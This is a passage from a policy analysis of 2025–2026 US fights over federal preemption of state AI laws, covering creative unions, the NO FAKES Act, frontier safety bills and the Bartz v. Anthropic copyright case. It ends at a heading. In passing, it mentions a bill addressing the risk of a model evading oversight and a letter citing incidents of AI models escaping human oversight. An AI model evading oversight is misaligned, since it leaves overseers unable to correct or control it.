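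Trump then acted without Congress, issuing Executive Order 14365 that December. The order directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force and agencies to look into using federal funds to discourage some state AI rules, according to Mondaq's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It also committed the administration to working with Congress on a national standard that would replace most state AI laws. IATSE said it was "deeply alarmed" and accused the administration of punishing states for protecting workers. The union defended a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, several Florida policies, and the two New York laws on synthetic performers and replicas of dead performers that Hochul had signed the day before. It did not mention California's SB 53, by then the only state frontier safety law in force or about to take effect.

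All these groups opposed preemption, but most attached a condition. The Human Artistry Campaign wrote that "before preempting state rules, Congress typically enacts a baseline of federal protection". The DGA objected to a moratorium before there was a comprehensive federal framework. The eleven unions objected to blocking state laws "before Congress acts". IATSE used the same words and agreed with Trump that the country needed a national policy. None of them said states should keep their powers after Congress had passed a good law.

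Safety groups ask for more than this. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations called for a "strong floor", meaning a federal minimum that states could always exceed. The dangers these groups worry about may come from systems that nobody has built yet, so they want states to be able to correct the standard if Congress gets it wrong. Performers have less need for state laws if they get a good federal law on replicas.

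The creative groups' condition was reasonable, and many people who dislike preemption would accept it. But by setting it, the groups also told the White House fairly precisely what they would want in exchange for their state laws.

### The White House's offer

On March 20, 2026, in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty different ones. Under the proposal, states could keep their general laws, including those on children, fraud and consumer protection. They could not regulate AI development, or penalise a developer when somebody else used its model unlawfully.

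Creators would get three things, though each came with limits:

- *Replicas.* Congress should consider a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody, satire, news and other protected expression.
- *Training.* The administration repeated its belief that training on copyrighted material is legal, but agreed to let the courts decide. Congress should do nothing that would influence them.
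- *Licensing.* Congress should consider letting rights holders negotiate with AI companies as a group without breaking antitrust law. It should not say when a company needs a licence.

The Recording Academy's *White House Proposes New National Framework for AI* called leaving training to the courts "a concession to creators" because they could go on suing. This seemed to give creators nothing new, since the lawsuits were already under way, but it looked better than Trump's position in July 2025, when he said he did not think AI companies could pay for all the copyrighted material they used.

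Safety advocates were offered much less. The White House wanted national security agencies to have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for any concerns, partly by consulting developers. It opposed creating any new federal body with the power to make AI rules. A law like SB 53 would presumably count as regulation of development, so it would disappear with no binding federal law to replace it.

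In *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, the Georgetown research centre CSET described preemption as the underlying goal of the White House's framework. The technology industry praised that part, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), while rights holders' trade groups praised others. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the studios, welcomed the administration's approach to training, licensing and replicas in its *MPA Statement on White House’s National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whose full title limited it to the section on creators. The association's members include Netflix, Disney and the film business of Amazon, which also develops AI models. The Copyright Alliance (2026) was also pleased, and neither group mentioned state laws.

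The Recording Academy did discuss preemption, and was optimistic that the exception for states' general powers could save the replica laws in Tennessee, Illinois and California. That is possible, but the White House did not list replica laws among those it would spare. A state law that holds the maker of a voice-cloning program responsible for what its customers do would also conflict with the proposed ban on penalising developers for other people's conduct.

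Two days before the White House made its offer, Blackburn published a draft bill called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would prohibit state regulation of AI outside a uniform national standard. She had stopped preemption nine months earlier because it gave artists too little protection, but her draft protected them extensively. It included a federal replica law and a way for copyright holders to subpoena training records, and it declared that unauthorised training was not fair use. The Copyright Alliance called the draft "thoughtful and comprehensive".

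### What SAG-AFTRA endorsed

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, responded to Trump's AI policy framework on March 26. It "welcomes" the framework as a whole, but uses the words "strongly support" only for the call for a federal law against replica abuse. It asks Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would create such a law. TheWrap's headline, *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*, is stronger than the union's statement.

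The union also agreed that the courts should settle disputes over training "without the need for new legislation". On licensing, it went further than the studios by insisting on its own right to bargain over the terms and on "fair revenue shares" for performers. It praised the idea that workers must share in the benefits of AI. Neither TheWrap nor Fox News' *Hollywood union praises Trump’s AI policy* quoted anything from the statement about preemption.

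The union almost certainly did not overlook the issue. It had signed the Human Artistry Campaign's letter in May 2025 and the eleven unions' statement in December, three and a half months earlier. It had also backed AB 412, California's disclosure bill. A ban on state regulation of AI development would probably rule out such laws.

SAG-AFTRA's silence may have meant consent. The union had said that states should not lose their powers before Congress acted, and this was a plan for Congress to act, so consent would not have meant a change of position. The union may also have thought, like the Recording Academy, that state replica laws would survive. Or it may have praised the parts it liked, as lobbyists usually do with an administration whose help they need, and saved its objections for an actual bill.

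The last explanation seems the most likely. The NO FAKES Act was at the top of the union's agenda in Washington that spring, along with tax measures for performers and film production, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Spring 2026* (2026). Its leaders were also relying on contracts. On the same day as the statement, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told a labour conference that collective bargaining had been "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). A union that can protect its members by contract has less reason to worry about who writes the laws, but bargaining does nothing about the risks that SB 1047 addressed.

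The union's support for the framework was a little awkward because its president by then, Sean Astin, had written to Newsom in 2024 that only SB 1047 dealt with the largest language models. California could not pass SB 1047 under the framework the union welcomed. The union has not turned against safety advocates, and it has signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside some of them. But it did not use this opportunity to defend the state laws those advocates care about.

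Neither IATSE nor the DGA seems to have published a response to the March framework. They could have welcomed it on the same terms as SAG-AFTRA without contradicting their earlier statements, so their silence may mean they were less impressed, or only that they were busy with other things. The Writers Guild's position became clearer in June.

### How a carve-out splits a coalition

Sponsors of a bill can use a carve-out, or exemption, to break up its opponents without persuading any of them that the bill is good. The two offers to creators, in June 2025 and March 2026, show how this works:

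1. A broad preemption bill threatens many unrelated laws. Singers, parents' groups and AI safety advocates all oppose it, each to protect a different law.
2. The sponsor looks for opponents who influence votes that the sponsor needs. In 2025 Cruz needed Blackburn, and Blackburn wanted to protect the ELVIS Act.
3. The sponsor exempts that law or offers a federal version of it. The sponsor's allies in industry can usually live with this. OpenAI and YouTube, for instance, have endorsed the NO FAKES Act, according to the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*.
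4. The group now has less to lose if the bill passes. It might even lose something if the bill fails, because the new federal protection would fail too. It doesn't need to endorse the bill. It can just stop spending money and goodwill on fighting it.
5. Legislators who had cited the group's objections can now vote for the bill. The remaining opponents have fewer votes behind them, and the sponsor can negotiate with the next group or ignore the rest.

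The 2025 attempt failed at the third step because Cruz's exemption was so badly worded that the people it was meant for did not trust it. The White House improved on it in 2026 by offering a new federal right, which is worth more than an exemption because it would protect performers in every state, including those without a replica law. It also meets the condition the creative groups had set.

The last step is untested because Congress has not voted on the March framework. The framework may also help creators less than it appears to, because it would probably end state disclosure laws, which the Human Artistry Campaign had called necessary for proving theft. A replica law does little for a novelist who has no famous voice to protect but wants to know whether a company copied her books. The offer therefore divides creators from each other as well as from safety advocates.

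### The Great American AI Act

Safety advocates received their own offer in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. Penalties for violations could reach $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Outside auditors would examine the companies twice a year.

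In return, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still enforce copyright and labour law and regulate how people use AI. But Trahan's office confirmed that California would lose AB 2013, which makes developers post summaries of their training data, and part of a law on watermarking AI content, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The sponsors were offering federal safety rules in a bill that would take a disclosure law from creators, whereas in March the White House had offered creators something at the expense of state safety laws.

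The main safety groups still rejected the draft. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it too weak to justify overriding the states. The legal scholar Charlie Bullock similarly concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it was the best federal framework on frontier safety so far, but that its preemption made it harmful on balance.

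Two weeks after the draft came out, more than 100 organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter asking Congress to reject it. They included the Writers Guild of America West, the National Association of Voice Actors, the Songwriters Guild of America and several musicians' groups. The Alliance for Secure AI and Economic Security California Action, one of the sponsors of SB 1047, also signed. In the letter, the signatories discussed both the ELVIS Act and bioweapons and made an argument connecting them.

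The draft's sponsors said states could still regulate how companies deploy AI. The signatories replied that this distinction does not work in practice. If a state forbids a model to help someone build a bioweapon, the developer has to comply mostly by changing how it trains the model. The developer can then argue in court that the state has regulated development. A developer could use the same argument against a law that forbids a model to clone a singer's voice. The signatories thought the threat of such lawsuits would deter state attorneys general, who have limited budgets.

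The argument is strong for rules about what a model may do but weaker for rules about how people use it. The law firm DLA Piper noted in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* that the draft did not apply after deployment or to laws of general applicability, and concluded that many state AI laws would survive. A singer could probably still sue someone who released a song in her cloned voice, but suing the company that built the cloning software would be riskier.

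SAG-AFTRA, IATSE, the DGA, the RIAA and the Motion Picture Association did not sign the letter, and none seems to have taken a separate position on the draft. SAG-AFTRA was campaigning that week for the NO FAKES Act. Two days before the letter, Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*, reported on an open letter by the union's members supporting the act.

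However, SAG-AFTRA was connected to the opposition through the AFL-CIO. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, two union presidents said they were echoing the AFL-CIO and summed up their response as "Hard no". A few days later, Astin won a seat on the AFL-CIO's executive council, and SAG-AFTRA's delegates spoke in favor of resolutions on global AI standards and the NO FAKES Act, according to the union's *Summer 2026* (2026). SAG-AFTRA left opposition to the draft to others, but it should not be counted as a supporter.

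### The frontier bills of late 2026

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising their draft, then introduced its safety part on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, the bill would preempt new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but would generally leave deployment and use to the states.

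Several safety groups now spoke more favorably of the bill. Rep. Lori Trahan's office collected praise for it in *What They're Saying*, where Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Encode AI's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, thought it "meaningfully better" than the draft, but still in need of work. Trahan's office did not quote any creative groups.

Successive proposals had put less and less of the creators' own law at risk, apart from disclosure:

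| Proposal | State replica laws | State disclosure laws | State frontier safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Exempt if the burden on AI was not "undue or disproportionate" | Blocked for five years | Blocked for five years |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Uncertain | Probably overridden | Probably overridden |
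| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Mostly spared, though critics disagreed | AB 2013 overridden for three years | Overridden, with federal rules instead |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Apparently spared | No general override | New laws overridden on audits, incidents and risk disclosures |

This may explain why creators are missing from the latest round. When ARI and its allies wrote to the Senate in September, they asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies, and for compulsory independent audits. They cited recent incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight. No creative union or trade association signed the letter. Public Knowledge did, and it employs one of the critics of the creators' licensing campaign, so safety advocates were also finding allies among people who disagree with rights holders about copyright.

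By early December 2026, there were three main proposals in Congress on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One was a revised FRONTIER Act. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties harmed by their models' unintended actions.

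No major creative union, label or studio association appears to have taken a public position on any of them. Some may be waiting for the SAFE AI Act to become a formal bill. But the response to Schiff's other AI bill suggests that creative groups will respond quickly when a proposal concerns their work. In February 2026 he introduced the CLEAR Act, which covers labelling and reporting the use of copyrighted works in AI, and the announcement included endorsements from IATSE and a licensing society for photographers and illustrators (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026).

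## The NO FAKES Act and its backing from AI companies

Congress already had a draft federal law on digital replicas when the White House offered performers one in March 2026. The NO FAKES Act would give every individual control over digital replicas of themselves. Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn introduced its latest version on May 20, 2026. The actors' union, the three major record labels and the Hollywood studios support it, and so does OpenAI, one of the frontier developers that safety advocates most want to regulate. Rights holders and AI companies are still fighting over training data, but they can agree on this bill because it does not regulate training and imposes few obligations on a company whose product has many uses besides imitating people.

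### What the bill covers

Coons and Blackburn amended the bill in June. The amended text, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic" imitation that people can readily identify as a particular individual. It can put that person in a recording, image or film in which they never appeared, or materially alter a performance they gave. The definition excludes authorised remixes and remasters.

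People can license this right during their lifetime but can't sell it outright. A licence lasts at most ten years and needs a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, so a studio could no longer rely on a contract that claims a likeness "throughout the universe". These limits don't apply where a union contract covers replicas, which leaves SAG-AFTRA free to negotiate its own terms. After death, the right passes to the person's heirs for ten years. They can renew it every five years, up to a total of 70, if the voice or likeness is still in authorised public use, for example because the person's old records are on sale.

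The NO FAKES Act creates liability for making an unauthorised replica available to the public and for distributing a product or service for cloning particular people without permission. The product or service must be "primarily designed" for that purpose, have little other commercial use, or be marketed for it. Making a replica in private is not a violation, and neither is training a model on someone's voice.

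In most cases people and companies are liable only if they know a replica is unauthorised, or deliberately avoid finding out. Platforms that host other people's uploads get more protection, because they are liable only once they have received a formal notice or court order, or have deliberately avoided receiving one.

The bill exempts replicas in news, documentaries, biographical works, criticism, satire and parody, as well as replicas that appear only fleetingly. None of these exemptions covers sexually explicit material. Nonprofit libraries and archives are exempt as institutions, and so are accredited nonprofit schools and universities when they are not seeking commercial advantage.

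The bill would also override state laws that protect voices and likenesses from digital replicas in "expressive" works such as songs and films. But it exempts those that existed on January 2, 2025, along with state laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, passed in 2024, would remain in force. New York's law on replicas of dead performers probably would not, at least for films, because Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025. SAG-AFTRA lobbied for that law and is now lobbying for the NO FAKES Act, which would largely replace it. The bill does not cover state laws on frontier AI safety, such as California's SB 53.

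### One cloned song

In 2023 an anonymous songwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", which used cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd. It had hundreds of thousands of plays before streaming services removed it, according to Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. Suppose the NO FAKES Act is law and a fan uses a general-purpose music generator to make a similar song in the voice of a living singer.

Under the bill, a fan who makes a song with a clone of a singer's voice breaks no rule, but becomes liable by posting it online knowing that the singer never agreed. The singer can then send the platform a notice, as can a record label with an exclusive contract for her recordings, acting in its own name. The notice must identify the singer and the song, and state a good-faith belief that the clone is unauthorised and that no exemption applies.

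The platform must remove the song as soon as it feasibly can, but the bill sets no fixed deadline. A site built around user uploads must also take a digital fingerprint of the file and remove later uploads that match it. The fingerprint has to be precise enough to make false matches practically impossible, so a second clone with different lyrics would need a new notice. Platforms have no other duty to look for replicas.

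If the fan thinks the removal was a mistake, perhaps because the song is a parody, they can send a counter-notice. The platform must pass it on to the singer, who then has 14 days to sue. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the song goes back up if she doesn't, but the committee text seems to let the platform decide.

If the singer sues and does not know who posted the song, she can get a subpoena from a court clerk requiring the platform to identify the fan. She can recover either $5,000 or her actual losses plus the fan's profits, whichever is greater. The court can also order the fan to stop and award punitive damages if the fan knowingly broke the law.

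The platform owes her nothing if it followed the rules. The company that built the music generator also owes her nothing, because people use its product for many other purposes, unless it advertised the product as a way to sing in her voice.

| Defendant | Minimum damages |
|---|---|
| Individual who posts a replica | $5,000 per work |
| Platform that made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work |
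| Platform that made no such effort | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work |
| Other company that publishes a replica | $25,000 per work |
| Company that sells a tool for cloning a particular person | Usually $25,000 per product, but $750,000 for an online service that made no good-faith effort |

### How the bill became easier for technology companies

The first discussion draft, from October 2023, was tougher on AI companies. It would have made anyone who produced an unauthorised replica liable, even if nobody published it. A singer could have argued that a service which generates a cloned song on request has produced it, whatever the user does with it. The draft also had no takedown system to let platforms avoid liability by responding to complaints.

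The sponsors added a takedown system in 2024. OpenAI and IBM endorsed the bill that year, and YouTube endorsed it in April 2025. By 2026 the sponsors had removed the liability for merely producing a replica. The committee text also explicitly protects suppliers of general-purpose tools. Nobody is liable for a replica just because they supplied the product that made it, unless the product falls into the narrow category of tools for cloning particular people.

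The May 2026 revision added the exemption for libraries and archives and made technical changes for music streaming services. Spotify and the Digital Media Association, a trade group for streaming companies, welcomed the changes but said the bill still needed work. In committee, senators narrowed liability for accidental resemblance to people who aren't famous, PYMNTS reported.

The companies' support grew as the bill became less burdensome for them, which suggests that the sponsors were bargaining with them. But that doesn't explain every change. According to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the sponsors added the counter-notice after criticism from open-internet groups. Earlier drafts gave people no formal way to contest the removal of their uploads.

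### What the supporters get

Performers get the most from the bill, which gives them a nationwide right and a quick way to get clones removed. It also lets labels send notices and sue over clones of their artists without waiting for the artists to act.

The film studios own valuable performances but also make films about real people, so they want protection that still lets them tell those stories. The bill would let them put a replica of a historical figure in a drama, as long as viewers would not mistake it for authentic footage. They could also keep using a licensed replica after the licence expired, if its terms allowed this. In its endorsement, Disney praised the safeguards for "legitimate storytelling". The Independent Film & Television Alliance, a trade group for smaller producers, welcomed the bill's "key preemption clause", since a single federal rule is easier for a distributor to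 follow than a different one in each state.

The bill would make it easier to sue YouTube and TikTok over replicas their users post. Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most lawsuits over user posts, has an exception for intellectual property, and the bill would put replica claims within that exception. In return, the platforms would get clear instructions for avoiding liability. These resemble the takedown system they already run under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law on online copyright, so they have much of the necessary staff and software. Smaller competitors might find the same duties harder to meet.

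OpenAI and IBM give up very little by supporting the bill. They can keep selling models that can imitate a voice, as long as they do not build or market them to clone particular people. They also avoid some future state laws that might have held them responsible for what their customers make. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company was "all in". Its support also lets OpenAI side with performers on an issue the public cares about without conceding anything on training.

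David Israelite, who heads the National Music Publishers' Association, endorsed the NO FAKES Act but said that "more needs to be done, including protections against unlicensed training". Blackburn has put unlicensed training in a separate bill, the TRAIN Act. More than 20 artists lobbied for both bills in Washington in April, according to *Blackburn, Welch Hold Roundtable with Over 20 Artists* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). The Authors Guild also endorsed the NO FAKES Act, although it offers most novelists little.

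The list of endorsers that the sponsors published in May does not include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or any AI safety organisation, though absence from the list does not mean opposition. Safety groups probably saw little reason to spend effort on a bill that already had the AFL-CIO, the American Medical Association and most of the entertainment industry behind it.

### Progress in Congress

The bill moved quickly at first. SAG-AFTRA organised an open letter that had drawn more than 16,000 signatures by June 16, Fuster reported, and the union's president, Sean Astin, warned that "unchecked AI can ruin lives". Two days later the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously. However, *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, by the lobbying firm Cogent Strategies, reports that the Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free-speech concerns at the meeting, and that the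 California Democrat Alex Padilla mentioned the burden on platforms.

On September 30 Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the vote unless a senator objects. Cruz objected. He had voted for the bill in committee but now said it was not ready, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Coons replied that it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz had blocked a separate AI safety bill the same way the day before, so he opposed both performers and safety advocates that week.

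Supporters were still campaigning in late November. Bryan Lourd, who runs Creative Artists Agency, one of Hollywood's largest talent agencies, argued for the bill in a New York Times essay (Galindo, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, November 21, 2026). The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December. It will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce it again.

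### The free-speech objections

Cruz asked whether the bill might outlaw the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares on social media, or the satire of The Onion. Blackburn answered that the bill was no threat to free speech and was aimed at online scams that would plainly be illegal offline. That is a weak answer to the question about satire. The bill's exemption for satire and parody is a better answer, and a court would probably apply it to most of what The Onion publishes. A court might find it harder to apply the exemption to a realistic video that a politician posts as a joke and many viewers take seriously.

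The more serious problem comes earlier, when the platform receives a complaint. A platform could owe at least $25,000 for leaving up an unlawful clone but loses almost nothing by removing a lawful parody, so most would presumably remove the video and leave its maker to object.

Under the NO FAKES Act, contesting a takedown notice is harder than sending one. The sender can sign the notice electronically, while the person who posted the video has to sign a counter-notice by hand in front of a notary, give an address and accept that they can be sued in federal court. The Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, published by a trade group for the adult entertainment industry, points out that the DMCA accepts an electronic signature. An anonymous satirist might well give up rather than meet these requirements, even with a strong case.

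The NO FAKES Act includes protections against bad complaints. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exemptions in good faith counts as a knowing falsehood. A platform that reasonably believes a video is not a replica owes only actual damages if it is wrong. These provisions should deter a celebrity's lawyers from sending notices carelessly. But the same penalty applies to false counter-notices, and a film studio can bear the risk of a $25,000 mistake more easily than a comedian with a small online following.

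The sponsors could meet much of this criticism by accepting electronic signatures on counter-notices and requiring platforms to restore a video if nobody sues. Neither change would weaken a performer's claim against an actual digital replica.

### The proposed trade for preemption

For safety advocates, the main danger is that Congress will pass the NO FAKES Act as part of a larger bill that also overrides state AI laws. In June 2026 the Trump administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for passing the NO FAKES Act, the Kids Online Safety Act and federal age verification, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026).

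In a news report carried by ArcaMax, a spokesperson for Blackburn confirmed much of this, saying the senator was leading talks with the White House on an "AI preemption package" containing the same three measures. The draft bill she published in March had already combined a replica law with preemption.

The two accounts differ on how much state law the deal would override. Stan described a deal to block state AI laws, apparently in general. The report on ArcaMax described "limited subject-area preemption" of some laws on AI and child safety. If that meant only that federal rules on replicas and children would replace state rules on those subjects, laws like SB 53 would survive. But the White House's March framework would probably have ended such laws, so the administration had little reason to accept a deal that left them in place.

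Cruz then failed to help broker an agreement on the larger package, and at an Oval Office meeting that summer he told Trump that it had no realistic path through the Senate, Raw Story reported, citing Politico. In September, Blackburn went to the Senate floor and asked for the NO FAKES Act by itself.

There is much less evidence that the bill's supporters wanted the trade. RIAA, the record labels' trade association, cited the White House framework as a sign of the bill's broad support in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026), and Creative Artists Agency had done the same in May. Citing the president's support is an ordinary way to persuade Republicans and is far from asking Congress to override state safety laws. In its letter, SAG-AFTRA asked only for the NO FAKES Act.

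OpenAI's motives are harder to judge. It would clearly gain from broad preemption, but it endorsed the bill in 2024, before the House voted for the moratorium. The bill was popular and would burden OpenAI little, so the company had good reason to support it whether or not anyone later traded it for something else.

### A precedent for holding developers liable

Some safety advocates might still welcome the bill because it could get Congress used to holding technology companies responsible for harm. The bill would remove Section 230's protection against replica claims and make some companies liable for how they design and market a product. If OpenAI accepts that principle for voice-cloning tools, it might find it harder to argue that developers should never be liable for their designs.

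But the NO FAKES Act's shield for general-purpose tools works against safety advocates' aims. If somebody used a general-purpose model to help make a biological weapon, a similar rule would protect the developer from liability for supplying it, because the developer did not design the model primarily for that purpose or advertise it that way, and the model has many legitimate uses. The most capable models are general-purpose, so such a rule would exempt nearly every system that safety advocates worry about.

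The bill is also designed for harm that someone can find and undo. A cloned song may embarrass a singer and cost her money, but a platform can take it down and a court can compensate her. Safety advocates are trying to prevent harms that a notice or a lawsuit could do little to repair, so they ask for testing before release. The SAFE AI Act, which imposes liability for a model's unintended actions, is much closer to what they want.

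An AI company could use the NO FAKES Act against such proposals. Its lobbyists could tell Congress that unions, studios and senators from both parties have already agreed that when people misuse AI, the user should be responsible, along with anyone who builds a tool for that purpose. Safety advocates could reply that a rule for cloned voices is a poor model for weapons, but they would be arguing against a law that many of their potential allies had campaigned for.

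The bill itself does not threaten safety advocates. It would protect people from a real harm and leave SB 53 alone. Advocates might even prefer that Congress pass it soon and separately from preemption, because the White House could then no longer offer it in exchange. But performers would then have less reason to help defend state laws the next time Congress tries to override them.

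## Copyright lawsuits and the $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement

The NO FAKES Act does not cover AI training, so creators who object to the copying of their work have mostly had to sue. In 2023, when the first of these lawsuits against generative AI companies were starting, a few AI safety advocates proposed helping to pay for them. They hoped courts would cut off some of the data AI companies depend on and so slow the development of dangerous systems. The largest settlement so far, in Bartz v. Anthropic, cost the company $1.5 billion but did not visibly slow it down.

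### The argument for funding creators' lawsuits

The proposal came from Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, a safety research programme. In *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling*, a funding request from 2023, Ellen asked for $40,000 to spend six months bringing creators and lawyers together, and suggested further grants of about the same size for legal research. He had already talked to leaders of the Authors Guild, the Concept Art Association and a voice actors' group. He also put the plan to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. His argument ran roughly as follows:

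1. Safety researchers do not know how to control very advanced AI, and companies are scaling up their models faster than the researchers are making progress.
2. Much of the copying that companies do to train general-purpose models breaks existing laws on copyright and privacy.
3. Court orders against the copying would restrict what the companies can build, and nobody would have to pass a new law or negotiate a treaty first.
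4. Creators are willing to sue but short of money, which safety donors have.
5. Later lawsuits could go after the companies' treatment of data workers, harmful uses of their models and pollution from their computing. Ellen's example was the Sierra Club, an environmental group that sued one American coal plant after another.

Ellen also thought lawsuits were harder to weaken than regulation, because a company can lobby a legislature but can only defend itself in court. He considered the legal case stronger in Europe than in the United States. A prediction market gave a 24% chance that US copyright law would make AI trained on scraped art illegal in 2027.

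One reader on the forum objected that companies could satisfy most creators by paying them fairly, which would do nothing about the risk of extinction. Ellen replied that creators also want to be asked for consent, and that the ones he talked to did not want large models reproducing their work at all. The reader also doubted that any case would end soon enough, given the likely appeals, and preferred to campaign for a worldwide pause in AI development. Ellen thought a pause would take even longer to arrange, noting that governments took from 1946 to 1968 to agree on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

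Another reader warned that a lost case can set a precedent for the other side. Ellen agreed and said this was a reason to prepare carefully. Another concern was that "nuisance lawsuits" would alienate sympathetic people inside the AI companies. One reader linked to research that Ellen took to mean a developer could train a fairly good chatbot on licensed textbooks alone. If so, restricting other data would matter less.

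A supporter of the plan compared safety advocates to environmentalists who want to stop a coal plant and find the neighbours already suing because it will spoil their view. The neighbours do not care about carbon and would be content if the plant were built elsewhere, but their lawsuit still causes delay and expense. The comparison is good, but it assumes that the neighbours want the plant stopped, and the plant would go ahead if they accepted payment for the lost view.

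### Bought books and pirated books

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic over nine of their books. *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the company acquired them. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies of books from three pirate collections: Books3, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). It could have bought books, but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog".

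Anthropic later grew nervous about training on pirated books, though it kept the files. In 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, who sent a few emails to publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse. Instead, Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

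Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic had used the books in several different ways, and that each needed its own justification under fair use. His ruling, the *Order on Fair Use* (2025), reached these results:

| What Anthropic did | Fair use? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copied books to train its models | Yes | Highly transformative, and the authors did not claim that Claude gave users copies of their books |
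| Scanned printed books it had bought | Yes | It replaced each paper copy with one digital copy and did not pass it on |
| Kept a permanent library of pirated books | No | It could have bought the books, and it meant to keep them "forever" for general purposes |

The authors argued that AI would flood the market with competing books. Alsup replied that this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to competing books. The authors also said that Anthropic had deprived them of a market for training licences. Alsup accepted that such a market could develop, but held that copyright law did not entitle authors to it.

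In a finding that bears directly on Ellen's plan, Alsup accepted the authors' own evidence that Anthropic could have trained its models without their books, or any books, by spending more on staff writers, engineers and electricity. If that is right, a ban on unlicensed books would have made Claude more expensive to build, and perhaps delayed it, but Anthropic could still have built it.

### How nine books became a threat to the company

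Under US copyright law, the owner of a work registered in time can claim statutory damages without proving any particular loss. A jury sets the amount for each work within a fixed range, which ordinarily starts at $750 and goes up to $150,000 for deliberate infringement. For nine books, Anthropic risked at most $1.35 million.

That changed on July 17, 2025, when Alsup allowed the three writers to sue on behalf of other copyright owners. His *Order on Class Certification* (2025) limited the class to books from LibGen and PiLiMi, which had good catalogues. He excluded Books3 because many of its file names were too vague to identify the book, and the scanned books largely because he had already found the scanning lawful.

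Anthropic multiplied the maximum award of $150,000 per book by five million books and called the resulting $750 billion "ruinous". Alsup answered that an appeals court had forbidden judges to refuse a class action because of the size of the possible damages, and that he would apply the range Congress had chosen. A jury was unlikely to award anything near the maximum, and judges often cut very large awards. But *Anthropic Faces Potentially Business-Ending Copyright*, an article from that month, calculated that even the minimum of $750 per book would come to $1.5 billion if only two million books qualified.

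Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to hear an appeal. It said it faced "inordinate pressure" to settle regardless of the merits of the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). Authors Alliance (2025), a writers' group, supported the request and warned that a forced settlement would leave important questions about authors' rights and AI unresolved. The two sides agreed to settle within weeks, and the Ninth Circuit never ruled on whether training was fair use.

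### What the settlement requires

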